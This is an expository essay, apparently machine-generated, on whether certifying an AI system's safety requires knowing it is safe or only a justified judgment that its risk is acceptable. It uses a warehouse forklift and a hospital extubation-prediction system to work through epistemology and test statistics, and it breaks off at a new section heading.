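# Should AI safety certification require knowledge that a system is safe, or a justified judgment that its risk is acceptable?

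## What a safety certificate claims and what would justify it

Safety certification is the practice of formally stating that a system meets a safety requirement, so that others can rely on the statement. The certifier needs authority to make it, usually from a government. Airliners, reactors and medical devices all go through some form of certification before anyone may use them, and lawmakers have begun to extend the practice to artificial intelligence. Some people hold that certifiers must know a system is safe before they sign, while others hold that they need only an acceptable-risk judgment, a reasoned conclusion that the remaining risk is low enough to permit the system's use.

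Suppose an AI system steers a driverless forklift around a warehouse where people also work, and an inspector has signed a certificate that reads "This system is safe." The owner buys the forklift because of the certificate, and the staff walk in front of it. The certificate doesn't specify whether the forklift will never hurt anyone or only that the risk of its hurting someone is below some limit. Whatever entitles the inspector to make the claim is called its warrant, which could be knowledge or a belief that has good evidence behind it but falls short of knowledge.

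| | Content: the forklift will never hurt anyone | Content: the risk of injury is below a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant: knowledge | Almost nobody could sign, because no evidence excludes every accident. | The inspector may sign if the risk really is below the limit and the evidence is good enough for knowledge. |
| Warrant: justified belief | The inspector may sign once an accident looks unlikely enough. A single injury then proves the certificate false. | The inspector may sign on good evidence, even if the risk later turns out to be above the limit. |

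As the table shows, what the certificate promises matters more than whether the inspector needs knowledge or only justified belief. If it promises that no harm will occur, requiring knowledge rules out nearly all certification. If it promises only that risk is below a limit, the two standards differ much less, mainly in cases where good evidence misleads the inspector or the inspector is right by luck. People who disagree about whether certifiers need knowledge may have different certificates in mind.

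### What "safe" means in a technical standard

The engineers who write safety standards have largely settled what a safety certificate claims. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A risk is tolerable if society accepts it in a given context, based on its current values, and the guide uses "acceptable" and "tolerable" interchangeably. Every product has some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the chosen safety measures are in place.

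ISO/IEC warn that the public wrongly takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They would rather replace the word, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and "safe" flooring becomes "slip resistant" flooring. By that advice, the inspector's certificate is badly drafted because it doesn't name the hazard and the objective.

However, ISO/IEC also explain the everyday word "safe" more loosely in the guide, as protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Suppose the forklift's cameras miss people in orange jackets under certain lamps. The forklift was never safe under the formal definition, because the staff faced an intolerable risk all along, but under the looser wording it was safe until somebody noticed the problem. An inspector can know a good deal about recognised hazards, so the looser wording makes certificates much easier to justify, but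 only because they no longer cover unrecognised hazards, which can still hurt the staff.

The level of tolerable risk can also change. ISO/IEC want drafters to review it when new technology makes improvements affordable, so a forklift could stop being safe even if the forklift itself stays the same. British regulators similarly require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Elsewhere a regulator may set a tolerable-risk threshold, above which nobody may carry on the activity. For the forklift, this might be one collision per million trips.

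### The argument for requiring knowledge

The demand that certifiers know what they certify has its most developed defence in the philosophy of language. Timothy Williamson proposed in 1996, and again in a 2000 book, that a single rule governs all assertion, which is that one must assert something only if one knows it. Williamson likens this rule, called the knowledge norm, to the rules of chess, which make chess the game it is. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson also compares asserting without knowledge to giving a command without the authority to give it. An inspector's legal authority comes from an appointment, but the authority Williamson has in mind comes only from knowing, so an inspector can easily have one without the other.

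The evidence for the knowledge norm comes from how people talk. Suppose the inspector says, "The forklift is safe, but I don't know that it is." This sounds absurd, yet it could well be true, since there must be many safe machines whose safety nobody has established. G. E. Moore drew attention to such sentences in the twentieth century, and the knowledge norm explains what is wrong with them. Under the norm, the inspector can properly assert the sentence only by knowing both halves. But the second half can be known only if it is true, so the inspector would have to both know and not know that the forklift is safe, which is impossible.

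Listeners also challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and speakers cannot easily dismiss the question by replying that they never mentioned knowing anything. In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) recalls driving to the hospital for the birth of a child and announcing that they would arrive in ten minutes. His two-year-old daughter asked how he knew that, and he had no answer. "Do you really know that?" is a more aggressive challenge, and "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still, which makes sense if knowledge gives a speaker the right to assert. The way people decline to answer questions is also consistent with this view. An inspector asked "Is the forklift safe?" can reply "I don't know", even though the question was about the forklift and not about what the inspector knows.

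The argument that bears most directly on risk concerns lottery tickets. DeRose (1996), in *Knowledge, Assertion, and Lotteries*, imagines a lottery with 20 million tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.999995% chance of losing, yet its owner does not seem to know that it is a loser, or to be in a position to say so flatly. The owner can properly say "It's probably a loser" and, DeRose thinks, even "It's quite certain that it's a loser." Adding more tickets can bring the probability of losing arbitrarily close to 1, but it does not make the flat statement proper. Williamson's explanation is that the odds alone never give the owner knowledge.

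If an inspector's only ground for saying "The forklift will not hurt anyone this year" is a low accident rate, that claim is a lottery proposition. "The chance that it will hurt anyone this year is very small" is not obviously one. So a certifier who accepts the knowledge norm can still certify a machine that carries some risk, but should claim that the risk is below a limit rather than that the machine will hurt no one.

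Critics have disputed all three arguments. A speaker can answer "How do you know?" by giving good reasons, without proving knowledge. People also ask "Are you sure?", which by the same reasoning would show that assertion requires certainty, a rule the philosopher Jason Stanley has defended. Ernest Sosa objects that "It is safe, but I don't know whether I know that it is" also sounds bad, and the knowledge norm does not obviously explain why. Others doubt that it is always wrong to say flatly that a lottery ticket lost.

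The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, that there may be no special rule for assertion and speakers simply represent themselves as knowing whatever they assert. A poorly grounded assertion would then be wrong because it misleads people. If so, an inspector who wrote "safe" based only on odds would still have done something wrong, because the warehouse staff would assume that somebody had found out that it was safe.

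### Reasonable belief as the rule

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, argues that the knowledge norm is false because people sometimes assert what they do not know without deserving any relevant criticism. Lackey proposes instead that a speaker may assert what it is reasonable to believe. The best-known example is Stella, a teacher and convinced creationist who recognises that the evidence favours evolution and tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella does not believe this and so cannot know it, yet she seems to have done her job properly. Similarly, an inspector who dreads driverless machines but can find no evidence to support that dread should presumably still sign the certificate.

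Igor Douven proposed a similar rule in 2006, that people should assert only what is rationally credible to them. He argues that this rule explains most of the conversational evidence as well as the knowledge norm does. He prefers it because he considers it simpler, since it follows from the general principle that people should do only what is rational for them to do.

Both rules permit the owner of a lottery ticket with one chance in 20 million to say flatly that it will lose, because that is reasonable to believe. Lackey and Douven have to explain separately why this sounds wrong. The problem is more serious in certification. Under either rule, an inspector could sign "this forklift will not hurt anyone" once an accident became improbable enough, and readers would take the sentence for a promise. Anyone who wants certificates to rest on justified belief therefore has a strong reason to insist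 that they be about a level of risk.

Several philosophers hold that how much evidence a belief needs to be reasonable depends on what is at stake. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a host serves a defrosted curry and remembers cooking it for a vegan dinner but isn't quite sure. It may be appropriate to tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that the curry contains none, but much less appropriate to tell a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose. An inspector could likewise ask for stronger evidence about a forklift that works among crowds than about one that works alone behind a fence.

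Manuel García-Carpintero focuses instead on the listener, and would permit an assertion only if it puts the audience in a position to know what the speaker asserts. This rule suits certificates fairly well, since they exist so that other people can rely on them without seeing the evidence. It also counts against the inspector's single line, because staff who cannot tell whether "safe" means "harmless" or "below the limit" learn neither from it.

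Some researchers have tested the rival rules on ordinary speakers. In a 2013 study, Turri described Maria, whose inventory of watches lists a 1990 Rolex that she does not own. Participants overwhelmingly said that Maria should not tell a guest she has one, which suggested that assertions have to be true. In 2016 Turri wrote that the knowledge norm had passed every experimental test "with flying colors".

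Later studies found the opposite. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out in 2019 that Maria knew her inventory was occasionally mistaken, and that asking what she *should* say differs from asking what she may say. When they changed these features of the study, the result reversed. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer 2021) then reported two experiments with 1,091 people. In one, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Most participants in each country thought that Bob should say she drives an American car (80% in the United States, 75% in Germany and 83% in Japan). In the other, a man at an airport tells a traveller which gate her flight leaves from. Nearly everyone approved when he had found the flight in the departure list, but only 2% to 12% approved when he had just a hunch.

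Justified belief currently has the better experimental support as a description of ordinary talk, but this evidence applies poorly to certificates, because nobody's safety depended on Jill's car and Bob held no official position. A society may reasonably hold its inspectors to a stricter rule than it applies to remarks between colleagues, so the experiments don't settle which rule it should choose.

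### Blameless errors and lucky successes

Because knowledge implies truth, a careful certifier can break the knowledge norm without being at fault. Suppose the inspector examines the forklift thoroughly, but the manufacturer secretly fits a cheaper brake the night before the signing. The certificate is false, so the inspector did not know that the forklift was safe and, by Williamson's rule, had no right to say that it was. Hardly anyone would blame the inspector. Williamson answers that the inspector broke the rule but is excused for having acted reasonably. Critics find this too convenient. They argue that if good reasons are enough to make an assertion acceptable, then the real rule seems to be that one must have good reasons.

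The disagreement affects a regulator's grounds for withdrawing the certificate. Under the knowledge norm, the certificate was improper from the day it was signed, which is already a ground for withdrawing it. Under Lackey's rule or Douven's it was proper, so the regulator needs a further rule to withdraw it. John MacFarlane has proposed such a rule for assertions in general, requiring speakers to retract any that turn out not to be true. A certifier who worked to a standard of justified belief, with this duty to retract added, would end up treating the forklift much as Williamson would, with less need to appeal to excuses.

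A certifier can also be right by luck. Someone in a café looks at the clock and tells a friend that it is 4.35. That is correct, but the clock stopped several days ago and the speaker happened to look at the time it shows. The belief is true and the speaker has good reason for it, yet most philosophers would say that the speaker doesn't know the time. Such examples are called Gettier cases after Edmund Gettier, who used two of them in a 1963 paper to argue that knowledge requires more than justified true belief.

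Suppose an inspector certifies a forklift because a collision sensor recorded no collisions in 10,000 trips on a test track. The sensor was dead, but there were in fact no collisions, and the forklift is exactly as safe as the certificate declares. The inspector is like someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. The knowledge norm rules this certificate out, while Lackey's and Douven's rules allow it as long as the inspector had no reason to suspect the sensor. The inspector will use the same sensor on the next forklift, where it would miss any collisions, and that is a reason against Lackey's and Douven's rules even though this certificate is true and hurts nobody.

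### What a clean test record supports

Unlike someone buying a lottery ticket, an inspector certifying a forklift doesn't know the odds. The inspector faces both chance, the variation that remains even in a well-understood process, and ignorance, a lack of information about the process itself. Someone might give even odds on the first toss of a fair coin and of a coin with an unknown bias. After a thousand tosses, they would be no better at predicting the fair coin, but they would have a good estimate of the other coin's bias. In a certificate about a limit, chance is part of the content, because the claim is about how often the forklift fails, while ignorance affects the warrant, because it determines how well the inspector can support that claim.

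Unquantified risk is the part of the residual risk to which an inspector cannot assign a defensible probability. For example, if nobody has tried the forklift on an icy loading dock, the inspector may have no basis for estimating how likely it is to operate safely there.

Testing can quantify some of the uncertainty about a system's safety, and the simplest method is the zero-failure rule. Suppose the forklift completes n independent test trips without a collision, and let p be its unknown chance of a collision on any one trip. The chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. By convention, the inspector rejects every value of p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the upper bound on p is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 10,000 clean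 trips, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below about 3 in 10,000 trips.

This bound still allows a forklift making 200 trips a day to have a collision about every 17 days. To lower it to one collision per million trips, the inspector would need 3 million trips without a collision.

The 95% confidence level is how often the method would give a correct bound if people repeated the test many times. It is not the probability that this particular forklift meets the bound, which depends on which designs are submitted for testing. Suppose 99 of every 100 designs have a collision rate of 4 in 10,000, and the other has a rate of 1 in 100,000. A poor design has a 1.8% chance of finishing 10,000 trips without a collision, and the good one has a 90% chance. On average, 1.8 poor designs and 0.9 good ones pass, so two thirds of the forklifts that pass have a collision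 rate above the bound. The method still meets its 95% standard, because it gives a wrong bound for fewer than 2 of the 100 designs on average.

If the test record is the only evidence that the forklift's collision rate is below 3 in 10,000, that claim rests on odds alone, as in the lottery. The inspector gave up "the forklift will not hurt anyone" for a claim about a limit to avoid this problem. The inspector could instead certify only that the forklift made 10,000 trips without a collision, and that a forklift above the limit would do so less than one time in 20. An inspector can know both things if the trips are independent and the sensor works, but they are not much use to a warehouse owner deciding whether to let the forklift in.

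The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 10,000 trips consist of 100 situations, each repeated 100 times, and the software always responds to the same situation in the same way, the inspector has only 100 independent tests and a bound of 3 in 100. If everyone on the test track wore a yellow vest and the warehouse staff do not, the bound does not apply to the warehouse. The formula gives the same bound whether or not these assumptions hold, so the inspector needs separate evidence for them.

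Engineers set out that wider reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The forklift's safety case would specify the building, the loads and the top speed. It would then divide the main claim into smaller ones, for example that the cameras detect people in this lighting, that the brakes can stop a full load in time, and that the test trips match the trips the warehouse will need. A person who distrusts the certificate can say which claims they doubt. Some engineers want the argument to be indefeasible, so complete that no credible new information would overturn it. Many philosophers require less than this even for knowledge, since they hold that people can know things on evidence that leaves some possibility of error.

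## A hospital AI system: can anyone know that it is acceptably safe?

Patients in intensive care who cannot breathe unaided need a ventilator, which pushes air into their lungs through a tube in the windpipe. Removing this tube is called extubation. If doctors remove it too early, the patient may struggle to breathe and need it put back, but the risk of infection and weakened breathing muscles grows the longer they wait. An AI system can help by predicting when a patient is ready for extubation, using data such as the level of sedation and the ventilator's settings.

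Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, use this system to argue that people can know an AI system is acceptably safe, even though they can never be certain. If they are right, a certifier who must have this knowledge can still certify a system, and requiring knowledge may differ little from requiring a justified judgment that the risk is acceptable.

### From a safety limit to "fallible knowledge"

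Suppose a hospital will accept the system if no more than 10 in every 100 patients it classifies as ready for tube removal need the tube put back. Choosing 10 as the limit, rather than 5 or 15, is a value judgment because it weighs the harm of removing tubes too early against the harm of leaving them in. Kaas and Habli hold that people make these judgments when they set the limit, before anyone claims that the system is safe.

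Whether the system stays within the limit is then a matter of fact. In Kaas and Habli's example, one engineer might call a lift safe because its cables are 100 times as strong as the load requires, while another insists on 1,000 times. The two may agree on how strong the cables are while disagreeing about the limit. Likewise, a doctor who thinks 10 in 100 is far too many can accept that the ventilator system stays within that limit.

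Suppose the system declares 400 patients ready in a trial and 24 of them, or 6%, need the tube put back. The developer includes this result in a safety case, and after reading it, the hospital's safety committee believes that the system is within the limit. Kaas and Habli adopt a theory called process reliabilism, under which a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably produces true beliefs. They add this condition because of Gettier cases such as the stopped clock. So if reading and understanding test results is a reliable way to tell whether a system meets its limit, and this system does meet it, the committee knows that the system is acceptably safe.

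Kaas and Habli call this "fallible knowledge", because the evidence doesn't rule out error. A safety case is an everyday argument rather than a mathematical proof, so a defeater can undermine its conclusion. For example, another hospital might start using the system, or staff might use it without training. If developers trained the system on patients at King's College Hospital in London, they might find that it misjudges patients in Tokyo.

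Kaas and Habli think that AI rules out certainty. Developers often choose a learning algorithm because it works well enough, not because they understand it best. They can inspect every connection in the resulting network and still not learn why it declared a particular patient ready. Detailed instructions for the nurses reduce some risks but do not establish how the software will behave. These limits do not rule out fallible knowledge, but Kaas and Habli concede that it too becomes difficult to establish when one system affects very large numbers of people.

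### When the claim turns out to be false

Knowledge implies truth. Kaas and Habli acknowledge this when they describe the committee as justified in believing the safety claim, "assuming the truth" of it. They also write that claims of fallible knowledge can turn out to be false. These statements are consistent only if "fallible" describes the committee's claim to know. If that claim is mistaken, the committee never had knowledge.

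Suppose the trial happened to enrol unusually healthy patients, and the true rate in this hospital is 14 in 100. The committee had good evidence that the system was acceptably safe but didn't know that it was, like the forklift inspector whom the manufacturer deceived about the brake.

Two committees could read the same safety case and approve the same system, one claiming to know that the system is within the limit and the other claiming a well-supported judgment that the residual risk is acceptable. Neither can check whether its claim is true except by gathering more evidence. When the rate of 14 in 100 comes to light, both should withdraw their approval. The only difference is that the first committee must also admit it was wrong to claim knowledge, while the second can maintain that its judgment was justified at the time. American medical-device law avoids the issue by requiring "reasonable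 assurance" of safety.

Requiring a reliable process makes more practical difference. Suppose the hospital's records leave out every patient who moved to another ward before needing the tube again. As with the forklift's dead collision sensor, the committee may reasonably trust the records, but its process is unreliable. This requirement is useful because a regulator can look for such faults. But a regulator who wants only an acceptable-risk judgment can also require a reliable process. "Fallible knowledge" then adds only the condition that the judgment be true, which nobody can check separately on the day of signing.

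Kaas and Habli also ask for less than knowledge in their advice on how to talk about safety. They recommend the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, under which speakers should be relevant, clear and truthful, and should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. Requiring adequate evidence is closer to Lackey's rule of reasonable belief than to the knowledge norm.

In a conversation imagined by Kaas and Habli, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will correctly predict when the patient is ready. The clinician says that there are always risks and that the machine only assists, then adds, "I am confident it will correctly predict" the right time. Kaas and Habli present this as a good answer, but it goes beyond the safety case, which supports only a claim about a rate. If the trial is a good guide, a clinician who gave this assurance to 100 patients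 whom the system later declared ready would be wrong about 6 of them. As with the lottery ticket, good odds do not justify a flat prediction about one patient. It would be better to tell the patient the rate and explain what the staff will do if the tube has to go back in.

### Whether the process is reliable

A reliable process usually gives the right answer, so the hospital needs some idea of how often the committee has been right. It also has to decide which type of process to measure. Reading test results may be reliable in general, but less so when the developer ran the tests, and less still when the patients came from another country. The same reading belongs to many types of process, each with its own success rate, which philosophers call the generality problem. For certification, the most useful type is probably the narrowest one that has a track record.

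AI safety research gives some reason for concern about such track records. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for research on alignment, the problem of keeping highly capable AI systems' aims compatible with human values. Under the code, researchers who make a major safety claim would commission at least one independent team to try to disprove it.

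Navaie's July 2026 pilot study examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, although nine substantively discussed limitations or residual risk. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so nobody has checked how closely another reader would agree. The 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment papers with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. A fuller study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is under way.

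In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Every group of papers scored zero for structured records of uncertainty. Navaie also describes the scores for independent verification as near zero, but they averaged between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four groups. The audit also gave credit for releasing material that would help others run their own checks, so it was easier to satisfy than the pilot's test.

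These papers are about how to train, attack and interpret AI models, so they differ from a hospital's safety case. The ventilator system's safety is also much easier to check, because the system has one narrow task and doctors soon find out whether a patient needs the tube again. The pilot therefore doesn't show that the committee's process is unreliable, but it does suggest that researchers can be open about their limitations even when nobody outside the team has checked their main result. A list of limitations covers only the problems its authors have noticed. If a second hospital repeated the trial, it might find the patients who are missing from the records.

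Navaie aims to make safety claims auditable rather than to certify systems, so that outsiders can reconstruct and contest those claims. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a system that may receive almost any input. This is a strong objection to certifying a general-purpose model, but a weaker one to certifying the ventilator system, because the hospital can largely specify its inputs and patients.

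The committee's process can also fail if its members don't understand what they read. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a good safety case may no longer be evidence that its makers understood the system. Developers are under pressure to release systems quickly, and they increasingly use AI to write documents that look coherent whether or not any person understands them.

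Barrett and colleagues would have each decision-maker sign a statement of personal understanding. Tests would check whether the signer can explain the safety argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The signer would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues also want the argument's simplifications identified and shown to be "true enough" for the decision. For instance, the ventilator committee treats all patients as having the same 6% risk. This is false, so the committee should ask whether some group's risk is much higher.

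Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about extinction from AI. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so no one knows whether the tests would show when a committee doesn't understand its safety case.

### How much "know" demands

Even if the committee understands the safety case and has a good track record, an engineer may still object that it doesn't really know the system is safe. In the NASA technical memorandum *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, Chen (2025) tries to explain why both sides can sound right. In Chen's example, John, a car buyer, reads expert reviews, takes test drives and looks up crash-test results before choosing a model. He says he knows the car is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, a safety engineer who designed part of the car's safety system,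 denies that he knows this. She thinks that John doesn't understand how the system works, and that even she doesn't know the car is safe, because she doesn't fully understand how her part fits with the rest.

Chen's solution is epistemic contextualism, the view that the standard for "knowing" something depends partly on the situation of the person using the word. Similarly, a driver can truly call a highway flat despite its pebbles and potholes, although it is nowhere near flat by the standards of an optics laboratory. On this account, knowing something means having ruled out the relevant alternatives in which it is false. For John, these include the possibility that the car failed its crash tests. Jeanine's job is to think about much less likely malfunctions, so she has many more alternatives to rule out before she can say that anyone knows.

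Chen also considers whether the standard for knowledge should depend on the situation of the person said to know, instead of the person speaking. Chen rejects this because John, a layperson, would then know that the car is safe by his own undemanding standard, while Jeanine, an expert who understands the car far better, would not know it by her stricter one.

A patient's family might say the committee knows the system is safe because the committee ran a proper trial. A software engineer might deny that the committee knows this, because nobody has ruled out a faulty sedation reading after the next update. According to Chen, both statements can be true.

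One could object that John and Jeanine don't really disagree, because they are using different standards for "know". Chen replies that Jeanine is claiming both that John doesn't know by her higher standard and that her standard is the better one to use. John can accept the first claim and dispute the second, perhaps because the small reduction in risk isn't worth what the extra certainty would require. Jeanine might also argue that John fails by his own standard, in which case they have an ordinary disagreement about whether he meets it.

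Chen's reply explains what they are arguing about, but it makes the knowledge requirement less useful to a regulator. The hospital cannot decide how much evidence to demand by asking whether the committee knows the system is acceptably safe, because it must first decide which failures the committee has to rule out. John's point about cost also belongs in a judgment about acceptable risk.

Chen thinks that regulation can get regulators and manufacturers to agree on which possible failures a manufacturer must rule out, so that both mean the same thing by "know". Regulation also helps buyers. If John knows that the car has passed federal safety rules, he can rule out faults that he could never have investigated himself. But Chen warns that rules that cover less than the public assumes can give people false confidence.

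For the ventilator system, a regulator might list faulty sensors, untrained staff, software updates and a change in the patient population. By that standard, a committee that had ruled out all four could say it knew the system was safe. If an unlisted fault then pushed the rate above the limit, the claim would be false, so the committee would not have known it, however carefully it had followed the list. The list therefore leaves out any unquantified risk that nobody has thought of. The computer scientist John Rushby's criterion would require a much longer list, because it asks for an argument that no credible new doubt would overturn.

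### What a mistake would cost

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that nobody can accept a scientific claim without making a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how low the Manhattan Project scientists had required the probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction to be before they set off the first atomic bomb.

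The hospital trial shows how this affects Kaas and Habli's argument. With 24 failures among 400 patients, a statistician can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 8.5 in 100, which is within the hospital's limit. But a committee that required 99.9% confidence would have to reject the system, because a system with a true rate of 10 in 100 would have 24 or fewer failures in about 3 of every 1,000 such trials. Two committees could therefore agree on the limit and all the facts of the trial but reach opposite decisions.

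So the hospital still has a value judgment to make after it sets the limit, because it must also choose a confidence level. Rudner noted that the customary levels have no rigid theoretical justification. Kaas and Habli come close to admitting this in a footnote, where they accept that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence is enough to meet a requirement. They could repair the argument by having the hospital fix both the limit and the confidence level before the trial. Even then, someone would have to judge whether the trial patients resembled the hospital's own, and decide how sure of that they needed to be.

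Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that the consequences of error matter but concludes that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A given probability that the batch is free from active virus might be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis, the answer will be wrong for one of them.

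Hospitals differ in the same way. Suppose there is a 95% probability that the ventilator system is within its limit, and that using it brings a benefit of 1 unit if it is. If it is not, a large hospital where specialists can replace a tube within minutes loses 10 units, and a small one with no specialist at night loses 30. Jeffrey would have each hospital multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results:

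- Large hospital: (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 10) = +0.45
- Small hospital: (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 30) = −0.55

Leaving the system off scores zero, so the large hospital should use it and the small one should not. Certifying it as "acceptably safe" for both would mislead the small hospital.

This calculation requires a probability that the system is within its limit, and a 95% confidence level does not provide one. Jeffrey admits that the approach depends on a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable. He also reports that many statisticians think people often have no good reason to assign any probability. That would be true in Tokyo before anyone had tried the system there.

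Jeffrey discusses a rule for such cases, called minimax, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Since using the system could cause a loss and leaving it off could not, a hospital following minimax would never switch it on. Jeffrey considers minimax too cautious as a general policy but suitable in some conditions, which nobody had yet managed to specify. Unquantified risk is therefore as much of a problem for people who want experts to report probabilities as for those who want them to have knowledge.

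Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists should only report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must have judged the evidence strong enough to accept it. Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept this hypothesis either, but he considers the objection one of the most serious to his view and concedes that the difficulties may defeat it. More recently, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for experts who advise policy makers, broadens his assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, and concludes that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons.

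Jeffrey's advice suits the statistician who analyses the trial better than it suits the certifier, who must eventually approve or reject the system. But a certifier can follow part of it by publishing the failure rate, the uncertainty and the kind of hospital that the approval assumes. A small hospital could then see that the approval was not meant for it.

### Knowing a probability

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people can know things that are only probable. Easwaran (2018), reviewing her book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, gives the example of someone looking for a restaurant, who may know that it is *probably* to the left without knowing that it is to the left. This probabilistic knowledge is enough to make walking to the right irrational.

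Moss represents the content of such a belief as a set of probability assignments. "The restaurant is probably to the left" corresponds to the set of assignments that give "left" a probability above one half. Someone believes it if their own assignment is in the set, and knows it if the belief also meets the other requirements for knowledge.

Judging the ventilator system involves two kinds of probability. "Fewer than 10 in 100 patients will need the tube put back" is a claim about how often something happens, and it is either true or false. "The rate is probably below 10 in 100" also expresses how confident the speaker is in that claim. After a trial of 400 patients, the committee may be unable to know that the rate is below the limit, but according to Moss's theory, it can still know that the rate is probably below the limit.

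In the talk *Probabilistic Knowledge and Legal Proof*, Moss (2018) applied the idea to civil trials, where one side must prove its case by a "preponderance of the evidence". On this view, the judge or jury must be more than 50% confident that the defendant is liable, and this confidence must amount to knowledge. A similar rule for certification might require the committee to be at least 95% confident that the system is within its limit, and require that confidence to amount to knowledge. A committee that based its confidence on records with missing patients would fail to meet this requirement, even if the system happened to be safe. This seems to be the most workable form of the knowledge requirement, because a certifier can meet it while admitting uncertainty about whether the system is safe.

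The hardest question for Moss is what makes such knowledge true. The restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear what fact could correspond to its being "probably" to the left. Moss doesn't think objective probabilities can provide the answer. According to Easwaran, she adopts a kind of expressivism, roughly the view that calling a probability claim true expresses the speaker's own confidence rather than describing a further fact. A regulator reviewing the committee's decision could then ask whether its 95% figure was well founded, but could not compare it with a correct one.

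Moss also explains John's confidence in his car differently than Chen does. On her view, John strictly knows that the car is safe only if he leaves open no possibility that it isn't. But people often speak loosely, as when they say that a meeting starts at exactly three o'clock, and John's statement is close enough to the truth for his purposes. A certificate has many readers with different purposes, so its author should write strictly and include "probably" if it applies.

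Moss's theory also affects what the clinician can tell a patient. Someone who hears a bird call can know that the bird is probably yellow if 90% of the birds that make that sound are yellow. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that a particular spectator at a rodeo stole a seat just because 90% of the spectators did. Moss explains this by saying that we have a legal or moral duty to consider that a person may differ from the rest of the group. Doctors plausibly have a similar duty to patients. If so, the clinician must still examine this patient before removing the tube, even though the trial's success rate was 94%.

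### A thousand approved systems

Small doubts about individual AI systems can add up when a national regulator approves many of them. Suppose it approves 1,000 systems, each with an independent 99.9% probability of being acceptably safe. The probability that all of them are acceptably safe is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is not. To reduce that chance to 5%, the regulator would need a probability of about 99.995% for each system.

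This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a probability of 99.9% is enough for knowledge. Suppose the regulator is lucky and all 1,000 systems are safe. On that view, it knows of each system that it is safe. People can normally combine the things they know, so it would also know that all 1,000 are safe, even though, by its own figures, this was more likely false than true. Either a probability of 99.9% is not enough for knowledge, or people can know each of many things without knowing all of them together. The first answer is supported by DeRose's lottery owner, who doesn't know that a ticket will lose even though its odds of losing are much higher than a system's odds of being safe.

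An acceptable-risk judgment avoids the problem. The regulator can approve every system and still expect about one of them to be unsafe, provided that it can tolerate the harm from one unsafe system and keeps looking for that system. Moss's theory also allows this, since the regulator can know that each system is probably safe and that probably at least one is unsafe.

The 63% figure depends on the systems being independent, and they may not be. Kaas and Habli point out that many organisations now adapt the same foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many possible uses, and that a fault in it could affect every product built on it. In the extreme case, all 1,000 systems are safe or none is. The chance that at least one is unsafe then falls from 63% to 0.1%, but if one is unsafe, every hospital has an unsafe system at once. The average number of unsafe systems is one in either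 case.

Chen describes the same issue in an aircraft with three computers, each of which can take over if another fails. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. But if a bug in their shared operating system causes the failures, the chance of losing all three is still 1 in 1,000. Engineers can give each computer different software, but nobody knows exactly how much this helps, and the new software may interact with the rest of the aircraft in new ways.

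A regulator overseeing 1,000 independent systems should expect to find a bad one and can look for it hospital by hospital. If the systems share a model, the regulator needs a way to warn all the hospitals or switch off all the systems at once. The 99.9% on each certificate is the same in both cases, so the regulator also needs a record of which systems share a model or training data.

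## Safety arguments that answer every doubt, and computer-checked proofs

The hospital's safety committee could approve the ventilator system while accepting that an unforeseen fault might show the decision was wrong. Some engineers try to make such surprises less likely. One approach is to require a safety argument to answer every credible doubt before anyone relies on it. Another is to prove mathematically that software meets its specification and have a computer check the proof.

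### Keeping the justification and giving up the truth

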